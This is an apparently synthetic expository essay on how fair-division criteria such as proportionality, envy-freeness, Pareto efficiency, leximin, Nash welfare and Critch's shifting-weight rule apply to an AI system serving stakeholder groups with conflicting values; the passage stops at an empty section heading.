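# Fair division criteria applied to an AI system's behaviour among groups with conflicting values

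## What is divided, and four tests of a fair division

Fair division is the study, in economics and mathematics, of how to split something, such as a cake, an estate, or a divorcing couple's furniture, among several parties so that each has reason to accept the result. People used working procedures, such as having one child cut and the other choose, long before there was a theory. In *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss (2010) dates the theory to the 1940s, when the Polish mathematicians Banach, Knaster and Steinhaus first treated sharing a cake as a serious mathematical question. Economists have since developed several criteria for judging whether a division is fair.

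A similar problem arises when one AI system serves many people who want incompatible things from it. An automated moderator on a discussion forum, for example, cannot both delete a post and leave it up. A stakeholder group, or group for short, is a set of people who want roughly the same behaviour from the system. When groups disagree, some will be disappointed some of the time. Researchers have begun to ask whether the economists' criteria, or similar ones, can be used to decide how to spread the disappointment.

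### Attention, outputs and decision weight

With a cake it is obvious what people are sharing. With an AI system it is less obvious, and the proposals differ.

One thing an AI system can divide among groups is its attention. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) simulate a system that guards five warehouses and can inspect at most one at a time, a stylised version of food inspection or pest control. Each warehouse is in a normal state, in a risky state or in the middle of an incident, and tends to get worse if nobody inspects it. The parties the system serves care about different warehouses, so when it chooses which one to inspect next, it also chooses whom to serve next. This is fairly similar to dividing a cake, because time spent on warehouse 2 is not available for warehouse 4. Unlike a slice of cake, though, one inspection of warehouse 2 benefits every party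 that cares about it.

Other work looks at outputs. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that helps secondary-school students find a university course. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want answers to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want prominence for their own agenda. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot replies with the country's top three computer science degrees. Some of the ten stakeholders will be happier with that reply than others. The problem is harder when a user asks about abortion or immigration and the answer has to present somebody's view first, at greater length, or alone.

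Decision weight is harder to see because it is part of the objective the system maximises. The designer multiplies each group's utility by its decision weight before adding the utilities together. Suppose a city uses one system to time its traffic lights, and the engineers count a minute of a bus passenger's waiting time as two minutes of a motorist's. Bus passengers have a decision weight of 2 and motorists a weight of 1, and these weights affect the timing of the lights although drivers never see them. Bachmann and colleagues expect that the right weights may differ from one stage of a system's development to the next. They want the people affected to set the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

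### The criteria

Most of the criteria are statements about utility, a number for how well an outcome serves a person or group in their own judgment. Such numbers may contain more information than people have about their own preferences. Endriss remarks that someone can sensibly prefer chocolate to potatoes without being able to say that this preference is two and a half times as strong as another. Comparing one person's number with another's is harder still. The numbers are still convenient, and nearly everyone in the field uses them.

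There are n parties, M is everything there is to divide, and A is a particular division of it. Party i receives the bundle Aᵢ, which has utility uᵢ(Aᵢ) to that party.

A division is proportional if each party gets at least 1/n of the utility that it would have from the whole:

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(M) / n, for every party i.

Each party measures the whole and its own share by its own values, so three people can each hold what they regard as more than a third. The idea dates from the beginnings of the field. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) traces it to Steinhaus's 1948 paper on dividing a cake.

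A division is envy-free if no party would rather have another party's bundle than its own:

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ), for every pair of parties i and j.

Economists usually credit this criterion to Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967. It extends to parties with many members. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2017), in *Asymptotic Existence of Fair Divisions for Groups*, consider groups that each receive one bundle to share, such as a university department whose theorists want whiteboards and experimenters want laboratories. They count a division as envy-free only if every member likes their own group's bundle at least as much as any other group's.

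In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) call proportionality a threshold-based notion and envy-freeness a comparison-based one. In one case from their experiments, four pirates divide ten items, which one pirate values at $236 in total. He receives a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to him. His share is proportional because it exceeds a quarter of the total, $59, and he can work that out without knowing what each of the others received. To know whether he has cause for envy, he must see the other bundles. If another pirate holds the diamond ($38), the radio ($32) and the necklace ($7), he would prefer that bundle, which is worth $77 to him.

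Pareto efficiency is a test for waste. An outcome A is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. Formally, there is no feasible A′ with uᵢ(A′) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every party and uᵢ(A′) > uᵢ(A) for at least one. This is hard to object to as a minimum, but it rules out very little. If one heir takes the entire estate and values every item in it, the division is Pareto efficient, because any change would make her worse off.

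The remaining criteria rank outcomes from better to worse, and so pick out a best one. The simplest adds up everyone's utility and prefers the larger total. Endriss points out what this permits: a division that leaves one party with 101 and the other with nothing beats a division that leaves them with 50 each. Maximin goes to the opposite pole and chooses the outcome whose worst-off party does best,

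maximise minᵢ uᵢ(A).

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off party. Suppose three parties could have utilities of 1, 7 and 8, or of 1, 3 and 5. Maximin treats these outcomes as equally good because the minimum is 1 in both, although the first is better for two parties and worse for none. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. Here it favours the first outcome, since 7 is more than 3. A leximin outcome is always Pareto efficient, because any alternative that made someone better off and no one worse off would rank higher.

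Nash welfare is a middle course between the total and the minimum. It is the product of the utilities,

u₁(A) × u₂(A) × … × uₙ(A),

or, what gives the same ranking, their geometric mean, the nth root of the product. The name comes from John Nash, who in 1950 proposed maximising the product as the solution to a bargaining problem. Utilities of 4 and 4 have the same sum as utilities of 2 and 6, but their product is 16 against 12, so among outcomes with equal totals Nash welfare favours the more even one. If any party ends up with zero the whole product is zero, however well the others do.

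Pareto efficiency, maximin, leximin and Nash welfare need only a list of utilities, whether these come from slices of cake or from a law that everyone has to obey. Proportionality as defined above mentions bundles, but Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) restate it without them in *Fair Public Decision Making*, where each person should get at least 1/n of the utility she would have if she could dictate every decision. Envy-freeness is hard to restate this way because people who live with the same decision have no separate bundles to swap.

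### Envy-freeness and proportionality compared

For ordinary goods, envy-freeness is the stricter of the two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are sharing four items, and each divides 12 points among the items to show how much they value them, as follows.

| | Bicycle | Camera | Guitar | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Proportionality requires that each of them get at least 4 points. If Ana takes the camera, Ben the bicycle, and Chloe the guitar and the lamp, their utilities are 4, 4 and 6, so the division is proportional. But Ana and Ben would each rather have the other's item. If they swap, the utilities become 5, 5 and 6, and nobody envies anybody. The first division was therefore also Pareto inefficient, since the swap benefits Ana and Ben and leaves Chloe no worse off.

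A proportional division can therefore leave some parties envious, but here an envy-free division is always proportional. After the swap, Ana values the three bundles at 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 12. She envies no one, so her own bundle is the one she values at 5, which is above the average of 4. The same reasoning works in general because the highest of a set of numbers is never below their average. Adding the n inequalities uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ), one for each party j including i itself, gives n × uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(M). Dividing by n gives the definition of proportionality.

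The proof assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of what its items are worth separately. If two skiers each get one ski from a single pair, neither envies the other, but both have far less than half the value of the pair. The proof also assumes that everything goes to somebody. If Ana, Ben and Chloe throw all four things away, no one envies anyone, but no one has 4 points.

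People also cannot always avoid envy. If two people want the same indivisible object, one will envy the other unless they destroy it, sell it or toss a coin for it, and even after a coin toss the loser will wish she had won.

### Policies, reward functions and RLHF

When these criteria are applied to an AI system, the counterpart to the division A is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action or answer in each situation, possibly at random. In the warehouse simulation, a situation is the condition of all five sites, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible situations, and the policy determines which site, if any, to inspect in each. A reward function is a numerical score of actions or answers that developers train a system to maximise. Alamdari and colleagues give each party its own reward function, with a penalty whenever an incident occurs at a warehouse that the party cares about.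 Party i's utility for a policy π is the reward it can expect on average under that policy, which they write Jᵢ(π).

One option is to add the parties' reward functions together and train on the sum. In the simulations, this produced the highest total reward by almost ignoring one of the parties. The result can also depend on how the reward functions are scaled, because there is no fixed common scale for different people's utilities. Doubling the scale of one party's reward function doubles its weight in the decision and may lead to a different policy, even though what the party wants hasn't changed.

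Developers commonly obtain a language model's reward function by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers fit a reward function r to many of these comparisons, often with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer z is 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more lopsided preference. The developers then train the model to give answers with a high score. They usually end up with one reward function for everybody. Where the people who made the comparisons disagree, the function is some sort of compromise, generally closer to the preferences of a group the more comparisons that group supplied.

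### Ten cases and three groups

Suppose an AI moderator must decide ten cases for a forum of 100 people, divided into groups of 60, 30 and 10. In every case, each group wants a different option. For example, the 60 might want to remove a post, the 30 to put a warning label on it, and the 10 to leave it alone. A person gains 1 when the moderator chooses her group's option and 0 otherwise. A split of 6/3/1 means that the moderator chooses the option the 60 want in six cases, the option the 30 want in three, and the option the 10 want in one.

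Aziz and colleagues study problems of this form, in which people like or dislike each option and a person's utility is the total share given to the options they like. They note that the share may be of time, money or probability. So 6/3/1 might describe ten whole cases, or a lottery in which the moderator picks which group to side with at random in each case, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. With a lottery, the utilities are averages, and the number of cases for a group need not be whole.

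Maximising total utility gives 10/0/0. Each case adds 60 if the moderator decides it for the largest group, 30 for the middle one and 10 for the smallest, so the total is highest when the largest group gets every case. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, describe the same effect with money. Italian taxpayers may direct half a per cent of their income tax to an organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than ten million of them directed over 300 million euros this way. If taxpayers could instead list every organisation they approve of, and the government divided the fund to maximise total utility, all of it would normally go to the organisation on the most lists.

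Nash welfare over persons gives 6/3/1. If the groups win a, b and c cases, the product of all 100 utilities is a⁶⁰ × b³⁰ × c¹⁰. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

60 ln a + 30 ln b + 10 ln c, where a + b + c = 10.

Giving a small extra fraction of a case to the largest group raises this quantity at the rate 60/a, to the middle group at 30/b, and to the smallest at 10/c. At the maximum these rates must be equal, since otherwise shifting a fraction of a case from one group to another would raise the quantity further. So a, b and c are in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10. This result depends on counting each person separately. If each group counted as one party, the product would be a × b × c, and the maximum would give each group 3⅓ cases.

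Leximin gives each group 3⅓ cases, because any other split leaves some group with less. The moderator can achieve this with a lottery that gives each group a one-third chance of being favoured. If cases must stay whole, the highest possible minimum is 3, with one case left over. Leximin gives that case to the largest group, because 4/3/3 leaves only 40 people at the minimum, while 3/4/3 would leave 70. Group size matters only in this tie-break. Aziz and colleagues write that leximin treats a unanimous group as though it were one person. They find this reasonable when a club offers its members important training, but unreasonable when a public broadcaster divides its airtime.

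| Cases for the 60 / 30 / 10 | Total utility | Utility of the worst-off | Geometric mean | Individual proportionality | Group proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0/0 (maximum total) | 600 | 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 8/1/1 | 520 | 1 | 3.48 | passes | fails |
| 6/3/1 (maximum Nash welfare) | 460 | 1 | 4.07 | passes | passes |
| 4/3/3 (leximin, whole cases) | 360 | 3 | 3.57 | passes | fails |
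| 3⅓ each (leximin with a lottery) | 333⅓ | 3⅓ | 3.33 | passes | fails |

All 66 ways to share ten whole cases among three groups are Pareto efficient, because one group can gain a case only if another loses one. This includes every row of the table and even 0/0/10, in which the ten people get their way in every case. Only an option that no group wanted would fail the test.

### A fair share for a person and a fair share for a group

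The last two columns of the table separate two possible meanings of a proportional share. Proportionality for individuals entitles each of the 100 people to a hundredth of the utility she would have if every case went her way. That utility is 10, so she is entitled to a tenth of a case. Any split that gives each group at least one case meets this very low standard, including 8/1/1, and with a lottery even 9.8/0.1/0.1 meets it.

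Under group proportionality, a group making up x per cent of the people should get its way in at least about x per cent of the behaviour. Bachmann and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for AI systems, with the percentages suitably weighted. The 8/1/1 split fails this test because the group of 30 wins one case in ten when its numbers entitle it to three. Leximin's 4/3/3 split fails because the group of 60 wins four cases when it is entitled to six. In this example the three entitlements add up to exactly ten cases, so 6/3/1 is the only split that meets them all.

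The two standards differ in how they treat people who want the same thing. If thirty like-minded people each have a claim to a tenth of a case, a single case satisfies the individual standard for all of them, since they all benefit from it, whereas under the group standard their claims add up to three cases. Aziz and colleagues define both standards and describe the group standard, which is the stronger, as a way to reconcile the conflicting demands that minorities should be protected and that numbers should matter. Picking one of the 100 people at random for each case and doing as that person wishes meets the group standard on average in any problem of this form. In the moderation example, the 30 will then win three cases in ten over the long run.

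The 6/3/1 split also maximises Nash welfare, which follows from a general guarantee that Brandl and colleagues report for dividing a budget. If a given percentage of people care only about a certain set of projects, the split that maximises the Nash product spends at least that percentage of the budget on the set. A group can get more than its percentage when its preferences overlap with another group's. Suppose the ten people who wanted to leave posts alone would be just as content with a warning label. A label now satisfies 40 people, so the Nash split becomes six removals and four labels. The ten get their way in four cases, although their numbers alone would entitle them to only one.

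A stronger requirement, called the core, also covers coalitions whose members want different things. An outcome is in the core if no coalition could use its proportional share of power or resources to make all its members better off. In the original example, with three separate options, 8/1/1 is outside the core because the 30 people could use their 30 per cent share to decide three cases instead of getting one. No coalition can improve on 6/3/1 in this way. A coalition drawn from the two larger groups would need more than six cases for some members and more than three for the others, but the 90 people in those groups are entitled to only nine in total. Aziz and colleagues prove that when people simply like or dislike each option, a split with maximum Nash welfare is always in the core.

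## Pareto efficiency and the weight each group gets in the AI's objective

Pareto efficiency is a modest requirement, and there is a good argument for meeting it before the other criteria. Replacing an inefficient policy with a Pareto improvement leaves no group worse off, so people who disagree about what each group deserves can still agree to the change. People who care most about the worst-off group have no reason to refuse it, nor do people who want the highest total welfare.

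Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, adds a practical argument for Pareto efficiency. He imagines two nations deciding whether to build one extremely powerful AI system together or one each. Unless both find sharing attractive enough, they will compete, and a race leaves each of them less time to make its system safe. Any avoidable loss in the shared system's policy makes separate systems more attractive by comparison. The same applies to a couple buying a household robot. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, mention office software that a team controls jointly and a security system that several companies or nations share. A system's principals are the parties it acts for.

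### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that connects efficiency with decision weights. Under certain conditions, a decision-maker who acts for n people must value every option by a weighted sum of their utilities:

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p).

Here p is an option, possibly a lottery; Vᵢ(p) is the utility that person i expects from it; c is a constant; and the w's are the decision weights, which are the same in every situation. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, but several later authors have proved the result.

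*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) sets out the conditions for AI systems. Each person's preferences, and the AI's, must be consistent enough to count as maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers one option to another must not change her mind when the same chance of a third option is mixed into both. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the AI must be indifferent too. Finally, the people and the AI must all use the same probabilities, a condition that often goes unstated.

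These conditions do not guarantee that the weights are positive. Pitis prefers this because it lets the AI go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. The weights are guaranteed to be positive only if the AI also prefers any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the aim of satisfying people's aggregate preferences, but the theorem matters to anyone who accepts that aim.

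A graph for two groups shows why efficient policies maximise weighted sums of the groups' expected utilities. Each policy is a point, with the first group's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second group's on the vertical. The AI can also choose between two policies at random, which makes every point on the line between them available, so the region of available points is convex. The efficient policies lie along its upper-right edge. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it with the whole region on one side, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights for which that policy has the highest weighted sum. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum is efficient if both weights are above zero, because improving one group's outcome without making the other worse off would raise the sum.

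The picture still applies when the groups disagree about probabilities, as long as each axis shows a group's expected utility calculated from that group's own beliefs. But the AI can no longer keep the weights fixed as it learns more about the world.

### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell show this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes but is not persuaded by it.

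If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r, and let the robot choose after seeing the cake. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake in half scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Bob gets it all if r is below 1/3, Alice gets it all if r is above 2/3, and they share it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch and Russell show that one of the two people still expects at most 20.

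### How the weights shift

Critch's main result is a rule that every efficient policy must follow. Suppose that the AI has made observations o₁ to oᵢ and has taken actions a₁ to aᵢ₋₁. With two principals, it must choose its next action a to maximise

w₁ × P₁(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) × E₁[U₁ | history, a]
+ w₂ × P₂(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) × E₂[U₂ | history, a].

The starting weights are w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that principal 1's beliefs assigned to these observations, given the AI's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from action a. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the corresponding quantities for principal 2, and each further principal adds another term. The rule is recursive because an action's value depends on what the AI will do afterwards, so one solves for the last step first and works backwards.

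The rule therefore differs from a fixed weighted sum in two ways. The AI judges how well an action serves each principal using that principal's own beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to the observations, so weight shifts towards the principals who predicted them better.

To prove this, Critch starts from the geometric argument, by which an efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] as things look at the outset. He then treats the weights as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. If it lands on 2, the same holds for principal 2. The expected utility in this imaginary problem is exactly the weighted sum, so a policy that is best for the imaginary problem is efficient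 in the real one. And since the imaginary problem has only one decision-maker, ordinary decision theory applies: the AI should treat its observations as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on principal j's side is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far),

which is the new weight. If the principals share the same beliefs, the P's are equal and cancel, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's formula comes back as a special case.

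Critch points out that the coin is fictional. Neither principal has to think that the colour of a cake has any bearing on whose wishes are right, but an efficient AI behaves as if it did.

For a numerical example, suppose that A and B start with equal weights. A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.2. If it rains, the products are

A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
B: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

and dividing each by their total, 0.55, gives A about 82 per cent of the weight and B about 18. Had it stayed dry, A would have had 11 per cent and B 89. If both repeat the same forecast every day, a second rainy day takes A to 95 per cent and a third to 99.

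Modest differences in accuracy can also shift the weights greatly over time. Suppose it rains on 60 of the next 100 days and neither side revises its forecast. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 4.5, and each dry day divides it by 8. After 100 days the ratio is about 1,170 to 1. A's forecast was out by 30 percentage points and B's by 40, but B has less than a tenth of one per cent of the weight. A group that revised its forecast in light of the weather would lose less weight.

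Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small simulation. An agent walks across a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five goes astray. In a world where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Principal 2 had given each successful move a probability of only 0.8, so after eight of them principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world with slippery ice, the first move went astray. Because principal 1 had given that a probability of zero, it immediately and permanently lost all its weight.

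### Whether the losing side has a complaint

Before the weather is known, A and B both like the arrangement, because each expects from its own forecast to hold about 75 per cent of the weight tomorrow on average. They cannot both be right, and the group that is wrong loses influence over everything the AI does, including matters unrelated to the weather. A minority on a forum could lose its say over what people may post because it misjudged how many posts users would report.

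Critch replies that any shared system must behave this way to be Pareto efficient. Suppose a designer protects B by never letting B's weight fall below 30 per cent. In general, A and B, each judging by their own initial beliefs, would both have rated some other policy at least as highly, and one of them would have rated it higher. B wants the protection after three days of rain, but would have traded it away beforehand.

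This reply is sound within limits, but it relies on an agreement that people may not keep or may never have made. Desai and colleagues worry that the losing side will want to end the cooperation. In their simulation, principal 2's prospects looked good by its own beliefs until the agent turned towards goal 1, when those prospects fell sharply. A referee for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, doubted that people would insist on efficiency to begin with, since they often seem to prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

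Critch also makes what he calls a critical assumption, that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from their disagreement. If Alice knows that Bob has seen a photograph of the cake, she should change her own forecast rather than bet against him. The AI also has to find out what the principals believe, and they may not tell it the truth. A group that cares what the AI does only on rainy days gains by overstating the chance of rain, because it gets more weight when it rains and gives up weight only on dry days, when it doesn't need any. Another referee thought that the rule would discourage cheating, because accurate beliefs are rewarded with more weight, but this group benefits from reporting an inaccurate one. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he has not solved.

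### Agreement for opposite reasons

A deeper objection is that the agreement to bet may not deserve much respect. Alice's and Bob's utilities add up to 40 if they split the cake but only 30 if they bet, because the winner gets 30 and the loser gets 0, whatever the colour. A bystander who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, instead of the 20 each would get from splitting. The bet is therefore Pareto inefficient by the bystander's beliefs, although it is efficient by Alice's and Bob's.

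Economists call an agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, but each camp believes that more than two-thirds of the electorate is on its side. Both camps therefore support deciding the matter by a two-thirds majority, but they agree only because at least one of them is mistaken.

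The recent work that bears most directly on Critch's result, Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), comes from this part of economics and does not discuss AI. It considers people who are unsure of the probabilities. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. In one state of the world the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other the figures are reversed. Both think the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann will not say that the status quo is at least as good, because at 0.8 she would expect to gain 10 from the reform. Bob will not say so either, because he would expect to gain 10 at 0.2. Yet the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that always defers to shared refusals like this one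 must, in most cases, count only one person's tastes.

The ordinary Pareto principle requires society to follow any preference that everyone shares. Older results show that if each person has a single set of probabilities and society must have one too, society can follow this principle and give everyone a positive weight only when they all hold the same beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this to people who find some sets of probabilities more plausible than others. Society must then give someone no weight unless at least one set is among the most plausible for everyone. Critch's AI avoids these results because it judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, not by a single set of beliefs.

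One alternative is to honour unanimous preferences only where people do not also disagree about which outcomes are good. Kurata and Nakamura describe a 2016 version in which society adds up its members' utilities with fixed weights and averages their probabilities. An AI built this way would ignore Alice and Bob's wish to bet and, with equal weights, cut the cake in half. Pitis suggests giving everyone the same probabilities, such as the AI's own, before adding up their utilities. He objects that Critch's bargain is socially suboptimal when the AI knows more than its principals.

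Honouring agreement only about choices on which people's beliefs coincide does not help much. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a problem called complementary ignorance. Suppose three horses race. One person knows that horse 1 cannot win and thinks horses 2 and 3 equally likely to win. A second person knows that horse 2 cannot win and thinks horses 1 and 3 equally likely to win. Both give horse 3 a chance of one half, so both are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. But their combined knowledge implies that horse 3 will win.

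How much a unanimous preference should count depends on whether the people who share it are well informed. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) makes this point about panels of experts, whose agreement is more persuasive when the decision-maker trusts the panel. For an AI system, it also matters whether the groups made a bargain. Shifting weights suit Critch's two nations, which understand the terms they are negotiating and can refuse them, but are much harder to defend for a forum's users, who never agreed to lose influence if their forecasts proved wrong.

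### Patience

Differences in patience also make the weights change over time. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3, but each day of delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. If the two values are added together, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20. So she plays today. She faces the same choice every day, so she ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value of the three.

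Pitis shows that to stick to its plans, an AI must multiply each party's weight at every step by that party's discount factor. With factors of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, work has 95 per cent of the weight after five days. An impatient group would lose influence in the same way, even if its forecasts were perfect.

Pitis thinks a long-lived system should not let the first generation's preferences determine everything that follows. He proposes pulling the weights partway back to fresh starting values at each step. In his simulation, where a preference for constant play gives way over ten days to a preference for occasional play, a moderate pull still gives the first day's decision-maker 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. A designer could use a similar pull to limit how much a group loses through bad forecasts. Critch's result implies that this would generally sacrifice some efficiency, as judged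 by the groups' own expectations, but the loss might be small.

### Weight is not share

Even with fixed weights and shared beliefs, a group's weight is a poor guide to how often the AI decides in its favour. In the moderation example, if the three groups have total weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the AI decides all ten cases for the first group, just as it would if it maximised total utility. It would do the same with weights of 35, 33 and 32 per cent.

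The cake example gives a different pattern, because half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one. Alice gets half the cake with a weight of 34 per cent and none with a weight of 32 per cent. If some cases matter more than others, a group with little weight can still win a few. The group of ten would win a case if its members had more than six times as much at stake in it as the members of the largest group, provided the middle group did not also care a great deal.

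Sudden jumps of this kind become more troubling when the weights also change. Suppose the group of 60 gave rain a probability of 0.2 and the group of 30 gave it 0.9. After one rainy day, multiplying each group's weight by the probability it gave rain yields 0.12 and 0.27, so the AI decides every remaining case in favour of the group of 30.

No choice of weights singles out the split of 6/3/1. If the three weights are equal, every split of the ten cases has the same weighted sum, and if they are unequal, the group or groups with the most weight take everything. All the splits are efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over another. Critch accepts that efficiency is not enough by itself, since a policy that serves principal 1 and ignores principal 2 is also Pareto efficient. He would at least require each party to do as well as it could without an agreement. He also suggests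 altering the utilities slightly, so that the Pareto frontier is curved and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

In the moderation example, a larger change of this kind makes each group's share proportional to its weight. If the AI replaces each group's utility with its logarithm and keeps the weights of 60, 30 and 10, the weighted sum becomes the Nash welfare formula that gave the 6/3/1 split.

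## Giving each group its share of decisions over time

A designer who accepts the 6/3/1 split must still decide which group gets which of the ten moderation cases. Cases usually arrive one at a time, so the system must often choose before anyone knows what will come next. The groups can also change from case to case, since people who agree about insults may disagree about satire. Voting theorists have studied both problems, and several researchers now apply their methods to AI.

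Bachmann and colleagues use group proportionality to test whether a deployed system keeps disregarding the same stakeholders over a long period. With their university chatbot, a single answer that omits a suitable university proves little, but the university has a complaint if the chatbot keeps omitting it when students ask about subjects it teaches. They add that the system would ideally also give priority to the stakeholders most affected by a particular outcome.

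In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) use the term "temporal pluralism" to describe a system that reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. They suggest that the simplest version satisfies each stakeholder a fair fraction of the time. But stakeholders can be satisfied in very different orders and still end up with the same fractions. They imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, someone records how often each friend has eaten their preferred kind of food so far, and the assistant's score is the product of all these numbers.

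Two friends share twenty dinners, and one wants Italian food while the other wants Indian. The score multiplies the number of dinners each friend has had of their preferred food, counted after the tenth dinner and again after the twentieth. Ten Italian dinners followed by ten Indian ones score 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0, because the second friend had no Indian dinners in the first ten. Alternating scores 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. A score based only on the final totals would be the same for both plans, since each friend ends with ten. If the score included the totals after every dinner, it would always be zero, because one friend has nothing after the first dinner.

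### Four standards for a sequence of decisions

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) sets exact requirements for a fair share of decisions over time. The same n voters take part in T rounds. In each round, every voter names the options she approves, and the system picks one option. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which the system picks an option she approved. If the system always picks the most popular option, 51 per cent of the voters can win every round.

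A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common. The guarantees cover every set of voters that agrees, so nobody has to register the groups in advance. The four guarantees differ in two ways. PJR stands for proportional justified representation, and EJR for extended justified representation.

| What a large enough group S can claim | S agrees in all T rounds and has at least ℓ × n/T members | S agrees in k rounds and has at least ℓ × n/k members |
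|---|---|---|
| In at least ℓ rounds, some member approves the decision | Weak PJR | PJR |
| One and the same member approves at least ℓ decisions | Weak EJR | EJR |

If a group of 30 per cent of the voters agrees in all 100 rounds, it has a claim to 30 decisions. If it agrees in only half the rounds, PJR and EJR still give it a claim to 15, but the weak versions give it none.

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the differences with four voters and eight rounds.

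| | Approves in rounds 1–6 | Approves in rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate and always agree on a, so Weak PJR requires that a, b or c win at least four times. Voters 3 and 4 agree in only six rounds, so Weak PJR guarantees them nothing as a pair, but PJR requires that d, e or f win at least three times. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f meets both requirements. But voter 1 approves only the two b's and voter 2 only the two c's, although the system could have satisfied both voters in each of those four rounds by choosing a. Both versions of EJR rule out this sequence because they require that voter 1 or voter 2 approve at least four decisions. The sequence d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a passes all four tests, and every voter approves four decisions.

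A promise to one member of a group is stronger than it looks, because it also applies to every smaller group within that group. Suppose 40 of 100 voters agree throughout ten rounds. If ten of the 40 approved none of the decisions, those ten would be a group with a claim to one decision, and Weak EJR would fail. Little more than this can be guaranteed. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the size a group needs for its claim under PJR is reduced even slightly, there are elections in which no sequence of decisions can satisfy every claim.

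### Three voting rules

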